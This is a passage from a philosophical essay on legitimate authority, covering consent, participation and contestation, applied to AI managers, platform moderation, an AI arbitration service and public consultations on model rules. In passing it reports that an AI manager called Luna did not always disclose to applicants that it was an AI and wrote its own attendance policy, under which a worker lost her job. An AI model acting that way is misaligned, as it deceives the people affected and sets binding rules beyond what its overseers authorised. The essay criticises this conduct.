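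The Encyclopedia offers two replies on Locke's behalf. The first is that Locke used tacit consent only to bring newcomers under an authority that its founders had created by agreement. The second is that anyone may make a proposal where no authority exists yet. A persuasive speaker could describe a government and invite people to object without fear. If nobody did, it is hard to see why their silence should not count as consent. The replies show that tacit consent could create authority. But the speaker's audience could object and stay where they were, an option that actual states do not usually offer.

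Simmons concludes that very few people have consented to the states they live under, and that those states have no authority over the rest. This is a form of anarchism, but a mild one in practice, because everyone still has a duty not to kill, steal or assault. Fives, in *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism*, thinks that Simmons's sensitivity to the variety of moral reasons should have led him to a different conclusion. If many kinds of reason bear on what people ought to do, authority may have several sources, including distributive justice. Even an obligation that someone has freely taken on may then give way to a stronger reason, as when the regime they promised to obey is unjust.

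### Refusing a just authority

If authority requires consent, a person can escape the authority of a perfectly just state by refusing to consent. She might refuse out of spite, or because she wants the benefits without the taxes. It seems strange that refusing for such bad reasons should free her from duties that her more decent neighbours have.

Simmons can accept that the refuser must still respect other people's rights, but he denies that it is always unreasonable to prefer solitude, or some smaller and less coercive form of cooperation, to a state. The objection does look sound for duties that people cannot work out alone. Everyone ought to respect property, for example, but somebody has to settle the rules that determine where one field ends and another begins. A person who rejects the state's rules and follows her own would not be treating her neighbours justly, because she would be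 ploughing land that they have good reason to think is theirs.

David Estlund tries to meet the objection while keeping the idea of consent. Most people believe that consent is void if someone gives it under duress or without knowing what she is agreeing to. As Nicolas Frank explains, Estlund asks why a refusal could not also be void. In Estlund's best-known example, a flight attendant on a crashed plane tells a passenger to follow her instructions so that they can help the injured, and he refuses. Estlund says that because his refusal was wrong, she has the same authority over him as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent.

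Frank argues that the theory has the weaknesses of both the natural duty and consent theories it draws on, and that it handles what he calls the Content Problem especially badly. Content is certainly a difficulty, because a real agreement has terms that the parties can read or remember, while an agreement that someone ought to have made has only the terms that morality would give it. To find out what the passenger must do, we have to ask what the injured need and what the attendant may reasonably demand. Hume's complaint then applies again, since the injured people's need seems to explain the whole of the passenger's duty, with nothing added by the consent he failed to give.

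Other philosophers ask only whether people could reasonably accept an authority. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably endorse for reasons they share. Gerald Gaus dropped the demand for shared reasons and held that a rule has authority if each member of the public has sufficient reason of her own to prefer it to having no rule on the matter. A churchgoer might have reason to accept a ban on Sunday building work because it protects worship, and a night-shift nurse because it lets her sleep. Gaus would count this in the ban's favour, while Rawls would ask whether there was also an argument that both could share.

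Reasonable acceptability takes people's own outlooks into account, which a simple test of good results does not. But much depends on who counts as reasonable. The Encyclopedia raises this problem for Anna Stilz, who requires that institutions reflect the judgements and priorities of the people they govern but allows the state to override dissenters who reject basic justice. If a refusal counts only when there was already a good case against the institution, the requirement makes no practical difference. If other refusals count too, some people may again hold out against a just state. Either way, the test can be met without anyone doing anything, so Simmons would say that it concerns whether a government is justified. Rawls's version is a principle about when the state may use force. A duty to obey requires a further step, and Simmons's demand for consent is strongest against that step.

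### What consent can do on Raz's view

Raz considers whether consent could create the special link between rulers and ruled that his critics find missing from the service conception. He doubts that it could. In "Government by Consent", he starts by asking why agreeing to something ever binds a person, a question that consent theorists tend to pass over. Not every agreement is binding, since a man who freely agrees to become a slave does not become one, and Locke would have said the same. Raz infers that people have the power to bind themselves only where it is good for them to have it.

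Consenting to an authority is a risky use of this power because it commits a person to orders she has not yet heard. Being able to make this commitment is good for her if the authority will help her do what she has reason to do, and bad for her otherwise. So her consent binds her only if the authority passes an independent test, such as the one the normal justification thesis supplies. But an authority that passes this test will usually have authority over her even without her consent.

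The argument gives good grounds for denying that consent is sufficient for legitimate authority, and consent theorists can accept this, as Locke's limits on consent show. But it does not establish that consent is unnecessary. Someone could hold that an authority must both pass Raz's test and have its subjects' agreement, just as a surgeon needs both skill and the patient's permission.

Raz does think consent can create an obligation to obey in some cases. A person may express her trust in a reasonably just government, or her sense of belonging to its community, by undertaking to respect its laws. She then has an obligation to obey that her more detached neighbour lacks. Raz compares this to friendship, which also creates duties. The role of consent is plainer in private arrangements, such as the example Raz uses to introduce his theory in *The Morality of Freedom*, where an arbitrator has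 authority to settle a dispute between two people because they have agreed to abide by his decision.

Raz also has a less demanding definition of consent than Simmons, who requires a deliberate undertaking. According to *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, Raz gives the example of a visitor who passes a notice saying that everyone who enters the park must keep its rules. She goes in to enjoy herself, with no thought of undertaking anything. For Raz, she still consents if she believes that her act will change someone else's rights or duties, that it will do so because she acts in that belief, and that onlookers will understand it in this way.

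Anyone can test a particular agreement by asking what the person knew, what she would have lost by refusing and whether she can change her mind. Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that the last question matters because consent makes an otherwise wrong act permissible, and withdrawing consent makes it wrong again. He applies the same reasoning to communities that authorise someone to govern them, and concludes that power must be open to public inspection.

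### Clicking "I agree"

The online seller had accepted the marketplace's terms of service when she opened her account, before its software misclassified her honest listing. Brilmayer's objection does not apply to this agreement, because the company owns its website and may tell people to accept its terms or stay away. That puts the company in a better position than the window washer, and arguably a better one than most states.

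It is less clear what the seller knew. She probably clicked because she wanted to sell things, just as the visitor entered the park to enjoy it. By Simmons's standard, she consented only if she meant to take on an obligation, while by Raz's it is enough that she realised the click gave the company some rights, as most adults do. But knowing that she has agreed to something does not mean she has agreed to everything on page thirty. Reading page thirty does not always help either. Lazar complains that when GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, refused a request, the refusal had only an unclear connection to the company's vague terms and could have come from any of several layers of the system.

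She needs to know what kind of power she is submitting to, but she does not need to understand the software, just as a patient does not need to understand anaesthetics. A short notice that a program may remove her listings and close her account, with some explanation of the grounds, would inform her better than the full terms do.

How hard it is to refuse depends on the seller. A retired man who sells old cameras for fun can easily take them to a fair. A seller who earns her living on a marketplace that nearly all her customers use would lose her trade by refusing, which puts her in a position a little like that of Hume's passenger. She can close her account whenever she likes, but her reviews and regular customers will not go with her.

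Many companies also reserve the right to change their terms and treat continued use as acceptance. This is tacit consent, so Simmons's conditions apply. A clear notice with a date would satisfy some of those conditions. But if the seller can object to the new moderation rules only by giving up the shop, staying is poor evidence that she agrees to them.

Even a perfectly informed and willing user can consent only for herself. Lazar argues that a platform's decision to promote or demote one person's posts may matter little to that person, but the sum of such decisions can shape a whole society's public debate. In his copyright example, governments have largely left enforcement online to platforms, and because platforms are liable if they leave pirated material up, they predictably remove too much. Someone who uploaded a lawful video may have accepted the filter, but the people who would have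 watched it did not, and neither did the citizens whose copyright law the platform has in effect rewritten. For Lazar, unauthorised power of this kind wrongs the whole political community. If so, individual users cannot waive the complaint for everyone else by accepting a platform's terms.

### Taking a job under an AI manager

A new employee usually signs a contract, so there is no need to infer consent from her silence, but it may be unclear what she has agreed to. People who take a job expect instructions about their work. An applicant who learns that software will set her hours, assess her and recommend whether to dismiss her can accept that or look elsewhere. If she finds out only in her second week, she did not agree to it when she took the job. Luna did not always tell applicants at Andon Market that it was an AI, and that omission undermines consent in the same way, however good its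 instructions were.

Many people take such jobs because they need the money. Need alone does not void their agreement, as Beran's insurance example suggests, and if nobody in need could make a binding agreement, poor people could not sign a lease. The need matters more if the employer caused it, for instance by letting a worker give up her old job before telling her who would be in charge.

Existing staff are in a worse position. Suppose a firm puts an AI manager in charge of its warehouse over a weekend and takes the staff's turning up on Monday as acceptance. They could equally have come because they need to pay their rent. Their silence would be closer to that of the board members if the firm announced the change a month ahead, described which decisions the system would make, and let anyone who objected keep a human supervisor on the same pay. Even Simmons might then count silence as consent.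 These steps would cost the firm money, which is presumably why an employer would prefer to rely on attendance.

An employee can withdraw her consent by resigning, and she doesn't have to leave the country. But she generally cannot withdraw her consent to the AI manager and keep the job. If no comparable employer has human managers, her right to resign protects her from this employer more than from AI managers.

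Her agreement has a further role in Raz's theory, because taking the job gives her new reasons, such as a reason to see that parcels go out on time, and a manager can claim authority by helping her act on them. On the service conception, then, consent can supply some of the reasons the manager must help her act on, but it isn't what gives the manager authority. Taking the job gives her no reason to work through her rest breaks, so on Raz's view an order to do so would not bind her even if she had signed an agreement to obey it.

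### Agreeing to an AI arbitrator

An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties to a dispute agree to obey, and their consent looks indispensable. If a highly accurate program read about two strangers' quarrel over a roof and sent them a ruling, they could ignore it. Raz can agree, because the strangers need a decision that will end the quarrel, and a ruling that only one of them accepts won't do that. An uninvited arbitrator would therefore tend to fail Raz's test for legitimate authority, however good its judgement.

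The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that has run arbitrations since 1926, now offers a service called the AI Arbitrator. AAA-ICDR (2025) announced its launch in November of that year for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. The Association's *AI Arbitrator* page now also lists commercial disputes of the same type. Diana Didia, the Association's chief technology officer, described the goal as preserving "trust, legitimacy, and party consent" as AI becomes embedded in arbitration (Didia (2026), in *Practical Exposure to AI*).

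The parties submit their arguments and evidence, the AI summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator, whom the AI selects from the Association's roster, approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the result. Either party may object to the arbitrator on grounds such as bias.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) make clear that the parties are agreeing to have the AI make a preliminary decision and a human review and finalise it. The Association's web page describes the AI more modestly, as mainly a tool for analysis and summary, with a human deciding every case. Which description is more accurate depends on how often the arbitrators change the AI's drafts. The parties cannot tell, because they never see the draft or the analysis behind it. Early users also had little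 past record to consult. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) reported that no award had been issued by March, partly because both sides have to agree to use the system.

A respondent can easily refuse the AI. The claimant pays $2,500, and the respondent then has ten business days to agree. Silence does not count as agreement, because the timetable starts only once she has accepted. If she declines and the parties' contract already requires arbitration with the Association, the case goes to its traditional procedure and the claimant gets the fee back. If there is no such contract, nothing can begin until both parties sign. By declining, she gives up the savings the Association advertises, 35 to 45 per cent of the cost and 20 to 25 per cent of the time. This meets nearly all of what Simmons asks for. But a respondent with an arbitration clause in her contract can refuse only the AI, not arbitration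 itself, and whether she freely agreed to the clause may be as doubtful as whether the seller agreed to page thirty.

Parties can also sign a clause agreeing to the AI arbitrator before any dispute arises, as Quinn Emanuel notes. The case then follows the rules in force when someone files it, so a builder who signs today may be accepting a procedure that the Association has not yet written.

Once both parties have accepted, it is harder to leave. The claimant can still end the case by not filing her main submission, since the Association then closes it unless the respondent has a counterclaim. If the respondent stops responding, the case goes on without her. The parties can also agree to take the case off the platform, or the Association can remove it as unsuitable. After the award, either party has ten business days to ask for corrections, and the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical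 and calculation errors. A court can then enter judgment on the award.

Arbitration would settle nothing if the loser could withdraw on seeing the award, so each party gives up the right to reject it in return for the other's doing the same. On Lazar's account of consent, this might look like a serious flaw, but an irrevocable commitment is easier to accept when it covers one dispute about one sum of money. An employee who gave a manager the same irrevocable power over her working life would be giving up far more, on matters neither could foresee. Parties unwilling to go even this far may agree at the start that the award will be advisory, in which case they get the arbitrator's opinion but can ignore it.

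## Participation: those who are bound should share in the decision

Either party to a building dispute can refuse the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator and settle the dispute some other way. A speed limit cannot work like this, because there would be no common limit if every driver could refuse it. But if no driver can refuse it, Simmons would conclude that it has authority over hardly anyone. Many democrats think instead that a decision can bind people who opposed it, provided they had a share in making it.

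Sharing in a decision is different from consenting to it. A voter on the losing side of a referendum has not agreed to the result, and Hershovitz, who makes a participation argument against Raz, does not claim otherwise. He points out that people can consent to a monarchy as easily as to a democracy. He also accepts Raz's view that consent generally cannot make an illegitimate government legitimate. If voting helps to justify authority, it must do so in some way other than by expressing consent.

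### Doctors, guitar teachers and governments

Raz's normal justification thesis is a substantive test of legitimacy, meaning that it depends only on the content of an authority's directives. The test suits Hershovitz's guitar teacher well, because he does not care whether her exercises come from an academic theory or from long experience, as long as he improves. A hybrid test would add a procedural condition, such as a fair or public process.

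People seem to judge governments at least partly by how they make laws. They object to laws made behind closed doors, even when they accept that a public debate might have produced a worse law. They call a government less legitimate when money corrupts its elections or when part of the population has no voice, and hearing that its laws are excellent does little to change their minds. If they are right, a government can pass Raz's test and still lack legitimacy.

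Hershovitz also argues that a government can fail Raz's test and still be legitimate. Suppose a town votes, after a fair debate, to raise a levy for a swimming pool. One resident has studied the figures and knows that stronger flood defences would be better for everyone. She would better follow the reasons that apply to her by giving the same money to the flood defences, so by Raz's test the levy may have no authority over her. Hershovitz would say that she should probably pay it anyway, because it can be more important for the town to decide together than to make the best decision.

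He adds that Raz asks the wrong question about democracies. Raz asks what could justify some people in ruling others, whereas citizens of a well-run democracy bind themselves, much as a football team does when it chooses a tournament or a couple does when they choose where to live. These comparisons are less helpful than they look, because the players joined the team and the couple chose each other, while most people never chose their country. That earlier consent may explain why the decision binds the players and the couple.

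The argument also relies heavily on how people talk about governments, and they use "illegitimate" for several different complaints. If an efficient autocracy sets a sensible speed limit, its subjects can fairly say that the autocrat has no right to rule them, and the lack of elections seems to defeat the autocrat's claim to their obedience. But they probably still have a duty to keep to the limit, because they would endanger one another by ignoring it.

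In a passage that Hershovitz quotes, Raz himself calls participation valuable in itself and says that it may justify putting up with somewhat worse decisions, though he thinks a democracy's legitimacy still depends on its making sound decisions. Hershovitz would put up with more bad decisions than Raz would. He also denies that the normal justification thesis can account for his point, since a thesis wide enough to cover every good reason for following a procedure would be empty.

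### What a person without a vote is missing

Hershovitz offers what he calls an embarrassingly short account of why democracy is valuable. Besides the hope that open debate will lead to better decisions, the first reason he gives is autonomy. Governments shape so much of people's lives that someone with no part in governing has less control over her own life.

But a vote gives each person little control in a large group. Suppose each of the other voters is as likely to vote yes as no. In a team of eleven, one member's vote decides the matter when the other ten split evenly, which happens about a quarter of the time. With a million other voters, it happens about one time in 1,250. The legal philosopher Les Green compares citizens to shoppers, who have to accept the prices they find. Hershovitz replies that citizens can also protest, petition and lobby, but most of them still have very little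 effect on the law. So autonomy is a better argument for giving people a say in a small workplace than for holding national elections.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal and political philosopher, starts from the fact that people who live together need common rules about things like taxes and schools, but disagree in good faith about what those rules should be. They can't leave the question to experts, because they would also disagree about who the experts were. Waldron thinks that if their legislature passes a law by a fair vote, they should respect it because of how it was passed, whatever its merits. Opponents may campaign for repeal, but meanwhile they should not look for ways to ignore or get around the law.

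Hershovitz agrees, though he finds it unclear how such respect differs from a duty to obey. Raz objects that people also disagree about what disagreement implies. If every dispute calls for a fair procedure, a dispute about procedures calls for another one, and so on. In practice an established legislature stops this regress, but someone who rejects the legislature will want a further reason to accept its rulings.

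Thomas Christiano bases his case for participation on public equality. He holds that a society should treat its members' interests as equally important, in a way that they can see. People tend to mistake what suits them for what is fair, and they understand their own circumstances better than other people's. So if an elite imposes its idea of justice, however sincerely, everyone else can see that their judgement counts for less. People who disagree about nearly everything else can still recognise an equal vote as equal treatment. On Christiano's view, a citizen who disobeys a democratic law because she thinks she knows better puts her judgement above that of her fellow citizens. This wrongs them, so she owes them a duty to obey.

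Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff are concerned with whether some people are the social superiors of others. Kolodny thinks people have a complaint against being subordinate to another, even one who is kind and decides well. If everyone has an equal opportunity to influence the decisions that bind them all, nobody is subordinate to anyone else. Drawing lots would also give everyone an equal opportunity, so the case for voting instead must rest partly on something else, perhaps the quality of the results.

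Viehoff compares citizens to friends. Two friends who want different holidays should not let the richer one decide just because he is paying for the car. If they have a fair way of choosing, each should go along with the result, because ignoring it would mean exploiting whatever advantage he has over the other. A landowner who ignores a planning rule because he can easily afford the fine exploits a similar advantage over his neighbours.

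These arguments avoid the problem with autonomy because they do not depend on a single vote having much effect. One vote in a million gives a person very little power, but nobody else has more, at least at the ballot box. These arguments also explain why a benevolent autocrat's subjects might resent him even if they have no complaint about his laws.

### The people who lose the vote

Hershovitz raises what he calls the problem of losers. Any workable procedure leaves some people with a decision they voted against. He asks whether they have really bound themselves and how far their obligation goes.

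Suppose 60 day workers and 40 night workers at a warehouse vote on ten questions about things like breaks, heating and parking. If people divide differently each time, nearly everyone wins some votes. If they always divide by shift, the night workers lose all ten, even though each of them had an equal vote. It would be hard to persuade them that they were governing themselves. Christiano thinks a permanent minority like this weakens a democracy's authority, because a majority that always shapes the common world to suit itself is not visibly treating the minority as equals.

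His theory also limits what majorities can do. If equal treatment gives democratic law its authority, a law that takes away some people's votes or basic liberties has none. Waldron is more reluctant to set limits that someone other than the legislature would enforce. He argues that people also disagree in good faith about rights, and that when judges disagree about them, they too settle the matter by voting.

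Hershovitz accepts that the duty to obey fair procedures "can go only so far". A procedure that kept producing disasters would undermine the autonomy and respect that made people want it. He also thinks that people want expert decisions more than defenders of democracy sometimes admit, which is one reason they elect representatives instead of deciding everything by referendum. In *Law's Legitimacy and 'Democracy-Plus'*, the legal theorist Sadurski (2006) asks whether a law must also comply with certain substantive values to be fully legitimate. He observes that the difficulty also affects Raz's side, because even if a law is justified, it does not automatically follow that anyone has a duty to obey it.

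### Judging democracy by its results

Instrumentalists think democracy is justified by what it achieves. Richard Arneson, one of the most uncompromising, points out that a vote is a small amount of power over other people, and denies that anyone has a basic right to such power. In his view, people would have no complaint about losing the vote if another system would better protect everyone's rights and interests.

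This view can explain much of what Hershovitz observes. Closed proceedings hide corruption, and governments tend to neglect people who cannot vote them out. The view can also count some of the benefits he lists as results, though they come from the procedure and not from the laws it produces. People who have no voice may become alienated and resigned, and John Rawls speculated that being expected to vote develops citizens' minds and characters.

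Voting can also improve decisions. In the earlier example, a warehouse worker was right about 70 returned parcels in every 100 and the software about 85. Suppose several workers, each right 70 per cent of the time, vote on each parcel and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote of three would be right about 78 times in 100, of five about 84 times, and of seven about 87 times, which is better than the software. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. A larger group is more reliable if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong. Workers who have all had the same poor training would tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them would help much less.

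An instrumental claim to a vote lasts only while the voters decide better than the alternative. If an update raised the software's score from 85 to 92, the seven workers would lose their claim to decide about parcels. Few people would mind, since later checks show who was right.

But suppose the software also draws up the rota. Parents want to finish work before school ends, others want overtime, and the owner wants the busiest hours covered. Nobody can check afterwards which rota was correct, because the staff disagree about what a good rota would achieve. An instrumentalist needs some measure of good results, and choosing that measure is part of the dispute. Waldron's argument is much stronger here than for the parcels. Expertise matters most where people can agree on how to recognise it, and Hershovitz similarly says that experts are harder to identify in morals and politics than in medicine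 or music.

### From the state to the firm

If citizens should share in making the laws, perhaps employees should share in making the rules at work. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in the 1980s that whatever justifies democracy in the state also justifies it in firms. Managers give orders that employees have to follow, and they can fire those who disobey. Elizabeth Anderson later called the modern workplace a form of private government, in which many employers have wide powers over workers who have no say in how those powers are used.

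Critics of the analogy reply that an employee chose her job and can leave it, whereas hardly anyone chose their state. Some add that owners have risked their own money and so are entitled to decide how to use it. Defenders can answer that people move between towns fairly easily, yet nobody concludes that mayors needn't be elected. Owners' property rights give them control over the building and the machines, but a further argument is needed to show that they also have authority over the people who work there.

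The arguments for democracy do not all apply equally well to the workplace. The autonomy argument gets stronger, because one vote among eleven can change the result. Christiano's argument gets weaker, since he ties an equal say to roughly equal stakes, and a firm may be one person's livelihood and another's summer job. Kolodny thinks that subordination at work is less serious if workers can leave, if the boss controls only a limited part of their lives and if a democratic state can regulate the firm. But workers may be unable to leave a large employer in a small town, and an employer that monitors its staff at home may control more than a limited part of their lives.

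These arguments support a share in some decisions much better than a share in all of them. Hours, surveillance and discipline directly affect staff, who know a good deal about them and disagree about what would be fair. Staff have a weaker claim to vote on which supplier to use. German law makes a somewhat similar distinction. Works councils, which employees elect, have a right of co-determination over the introduction of technical devices that monitor behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides cannot agree. A German employer with a works council therefore could not introduce an AI manager that tracks staff without the council's agreement or a decision by the board.

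An AI manager could make participation easier, for example by asking a thousand employees about their preferred shifts every week. But if the system is free to ignore the answers, or if the owner has told it to minimise wages whatever the staff prefer, the employees have given it information but have no share in the decision.

### Who is bound by a model's rules?

Deciding who should participate, and how much say each should have, is in some ways harder for a platform. An online marketplace's rules bind millions of sellers in many countries, who may have little in common apart from using the site. Some depend on it for their living, while others sell a single used item. The rules also affect buyers, rivals and the public. A vote among account holders would leave out many people with something at stake, and would give an occasional seller the same weight as someone whose business depends on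 the result.

AI providers raise a further question because they address their rules to the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports, for example, that Microsoft's code of conduct takes precedence over an operator's policies, which take precedence over a user's instructions.

These rules affect the business and the user only indirectly, when the model refuses a request or carries it out differently from how they asked. Neither response imposes a new duty on them.

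The democratic arguments therefore apply more strongly to some of a model's rules than to others. People who dislike a rule that only makes a chatbot more formal have the sort of complaint they might have about a newspaper's style. The case for giving people a share in the decision is stronger when a rule determines which political arguments hundreds of millions of people can get help with, or what an AI manager may demand of its staff. Kolodny's complaint would then be against the company and the people who run it, because they make the rules that everyone else has to adapt to.

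### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write rules for an AI model. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company did this because its employees had written Claude's existing constitution and so had an outsized role in choosing the model's values.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because participants in an unscreened pilot had submitted confused and irrelevant statements. The screening made the answers more useful, but it excluded people who have no interest in AI systems and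 might still have to live with them.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 examples to start with, and participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements it judged hateful, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. The removed statements included a proposal to keep AI from people with criminal records and a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity. The organisers rejected the second because the model had no means of doing so.

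The method for choosing among the remaining statements was meant to address the problem of permanent minorities. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two figures. Suppose one group contains 80 per cent of participants. If 95 per cent of that group and 60 per cent of the smaller one support a statement, it has 88 per cent support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports is slightly less popular but scores 0.74. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have been included. If the warehouse had used this rule, the day workers could not have won all ten votes.

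Huang and colleagues, not the participants, set the cut-off. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, partly because they knew that training worked with a document of about that size. More than half of the statements scored below the cut-off. Those that failed because the groups did not agree on them included a demand to put the common good before individual rights and a demand to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Requiring agreement from both groups protects minorities, but it also leaves the most divisive questions to whoever writes the rest of the document.

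According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), the public's list had 75 principles, against 58 in Anthropic's version. The two overlapped by about half. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one small model on each list, using another model to judge which of two answers better fitted a given principle. The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. Both models' answers were closer to the views of liberals than to those of conservatives, so changing who wrote the rules did not remove that slant.

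These were test models, and Anthropic had not promised to use the public's list in its products. The company did add a new principle from this research, encouraging respect for disability rights, according to its 2024 technical report on the Claude 3 models. The participants had no say in which of their principles the company adopted.

### OpenAI's survey and its successors

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. Participants did not read or vote on the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for model behaviour.

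The company then had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it sounds because of two problems that OpenAI acknowledges: the Spec leaves much open to interpretation, and the AI model that applied it had already learned from data about human preferences.

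Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. The reviewers also weighed risks that participants had not been asked to consider, such as large-scale political persuasion aimed at individuals. They were less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, and it concedes that a process with so many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy".

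OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's normal procedure for changing the document. Any employee may propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Outsiders, including users, can send feedback, which the company says has led to many changes, but only staff can approve a change.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution with a much longer document. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers and list several Claude models among the authors, so the AI system that the rules govern had some part in writing them. There were more than a dozen reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and one of the reviewers,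 noted that Anthropic does not present the document as a constitution "flowing from the governed".

Amanda Askell, who wrote most of Claude's constitution, told W Magazine in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that she hopes to extend consultation to the major religious and political groups in the United States and then to other countries. One person had already pointed out that Claude avoids mentioning religion to people who are grieving, although many believers would welcome it. Such a comment can improve a model whether or not the person who made it has any power. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, observes that the constitution gives final authority to Anthropic's own decision-making processes.

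Microsoft held the most open consultation of 2026, in that anyone could respond. It published a draft code of conduct for its models in September and gave the public six weeks to comment. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company had already consulted experts and business leaders and held focus groups with the public. It asked for help with what it called the hard parts, such as how to make "human flourishing" more concrete. In an interview carried by The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, mentioned another open question, whether an AI should respect a user's boundaries. The company planned to revise the draft itself and use the result to guide its models from 2027. Respondents could influence the wording but had no vote on it. An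 open call also tends to attract people with time and strong opinions, a bias that a representative sample avoids.

### Market research or a share in power?

A company that asks a sample of people what they want and then decides for itself what to make is doing market research. Axios described Anthropic's exercise as commissioned polling, and the description fits OpenAI's survey about as well. Both companies chose whom to ask and framed the questions. Microsoft let anyone respond to its draft, but all three companies kept the final decision for themselves.

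From 2009, Facebook promised that user votes on policy changes would be binding if 30 per cent of active users took part. In December 2012, nearly nine in ten voters opposed changes that included abolishing these votes. But only about 670,000 people voted, far short of the roughly 300 million required, so Facebook made the changes anyway. With so few people voting, the scheme was hardly a model of self-government. Still, with enough turnout, the promise would have forced Facebook to accept a result it disliked, and none of the AI companies has promised that.

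The developers have a reasonable case for what they did. Somebody has to choose how a model behaves, and OpenAI says no single person or institution should make that choice for everyone. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* adds that the public can understand and influence written principles more easily than other training methods. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their data, which firms seldom do with market research. Anthropic also listed its judgement calls and admitted that some may have been mistaken. Participants who had ranked a few answers in isolation were poorly placed to decide the rules, and some had judged erotica, for example, without considering children's safety.

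These are good reasons to consult people and to be cautious about what they say. The reasons show that public input can make a model's rules better informed, which Raz would count in the rules' favour, but not that the public shares authority over them. Anthropic claims too much when it says in a policy memo that the method increases accountability, because nobody outside the company could hold it to the result.

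In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) doubts that companies or anyone else should try to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that the call for participation does not answer a genuine demand for legitimacy, and that it duplicates the work of existing institutions. He adds that participation takes time and money, which can itself lead to injustice, and that the public may overlook moral problems or create new ones. He also thinks participation is not the right response to the injustices that prompted the call. He would prefer to make the existing executive and administrative parts of government more democratic.

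His first objection is persuasive about the tone of a chatbot but much less so about rules that determine what people must do at work. The charge of duplication applies only where governments are regulating the matter. There, a citizen already has a vote, which counts for more than a place on a company's panel because the company has to obey the law. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that several common arguments against democratizing AI rest on misconceptions, though they accept that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means.

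Some of that disagreement is about who should run the process. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Their subject is how fast AI should develop, but independence would also answer much of the complaint about market research, since the companies would no longer choose the participants or the questions. People would still have a share in power only if someone made the companies follow the assembly's conclusions.

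An assembly of this kind would have little in common with the situation at Andon Market. The worker lost the job under an attendance policy that Luna had written on its own, and Andon Labs could have given the staff a say in it by holding a meeting.

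## Contestation: those who are bound must be able to demand reasons and a review

A staff meeting might have given Andon Market a fairer attendance policy, but a worker who thought the managers had misapplied it in dismissing her would still have needed to hear their reasons and have someone with the power to reverse the decision review it. An appeal lets a person challenge how a rule was applied to her, which a vote on the rule does not. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends such challenges as a protection for people's freedom. Lazar argues that without explanations, citizens cannot tell whether those who govern them have any right to do so.

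### The doorkeeper who never shuts a door

Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors, including doors the person doesn't want to go through. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can close a door whenever he likes. If there is one, people go through only because he lets them, even if he has never stopped anyone.

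Pettit calls this kind of subjection domination. The idea goes back to Roman republicans, who thought a slave was unfree even under a kindly master. Pettit's modern example is an employer who can legally fire anyone at will. The employer may be patient and fair, but employees can speak their minds only as long as the employer stays that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) describes people in this position as having "no come-back" against the decisions on which their welfare depends.

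Pettit's test for freedom from domination is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A courier who laughs at her dispatcher's jokes because he could close her account has such a reason, even if he is a decent man who never closes anyone's. An AI manager could therefore pass Raz's test for authority, which concerns how good its orders are, while its staff remained dominated because no one could check its power.

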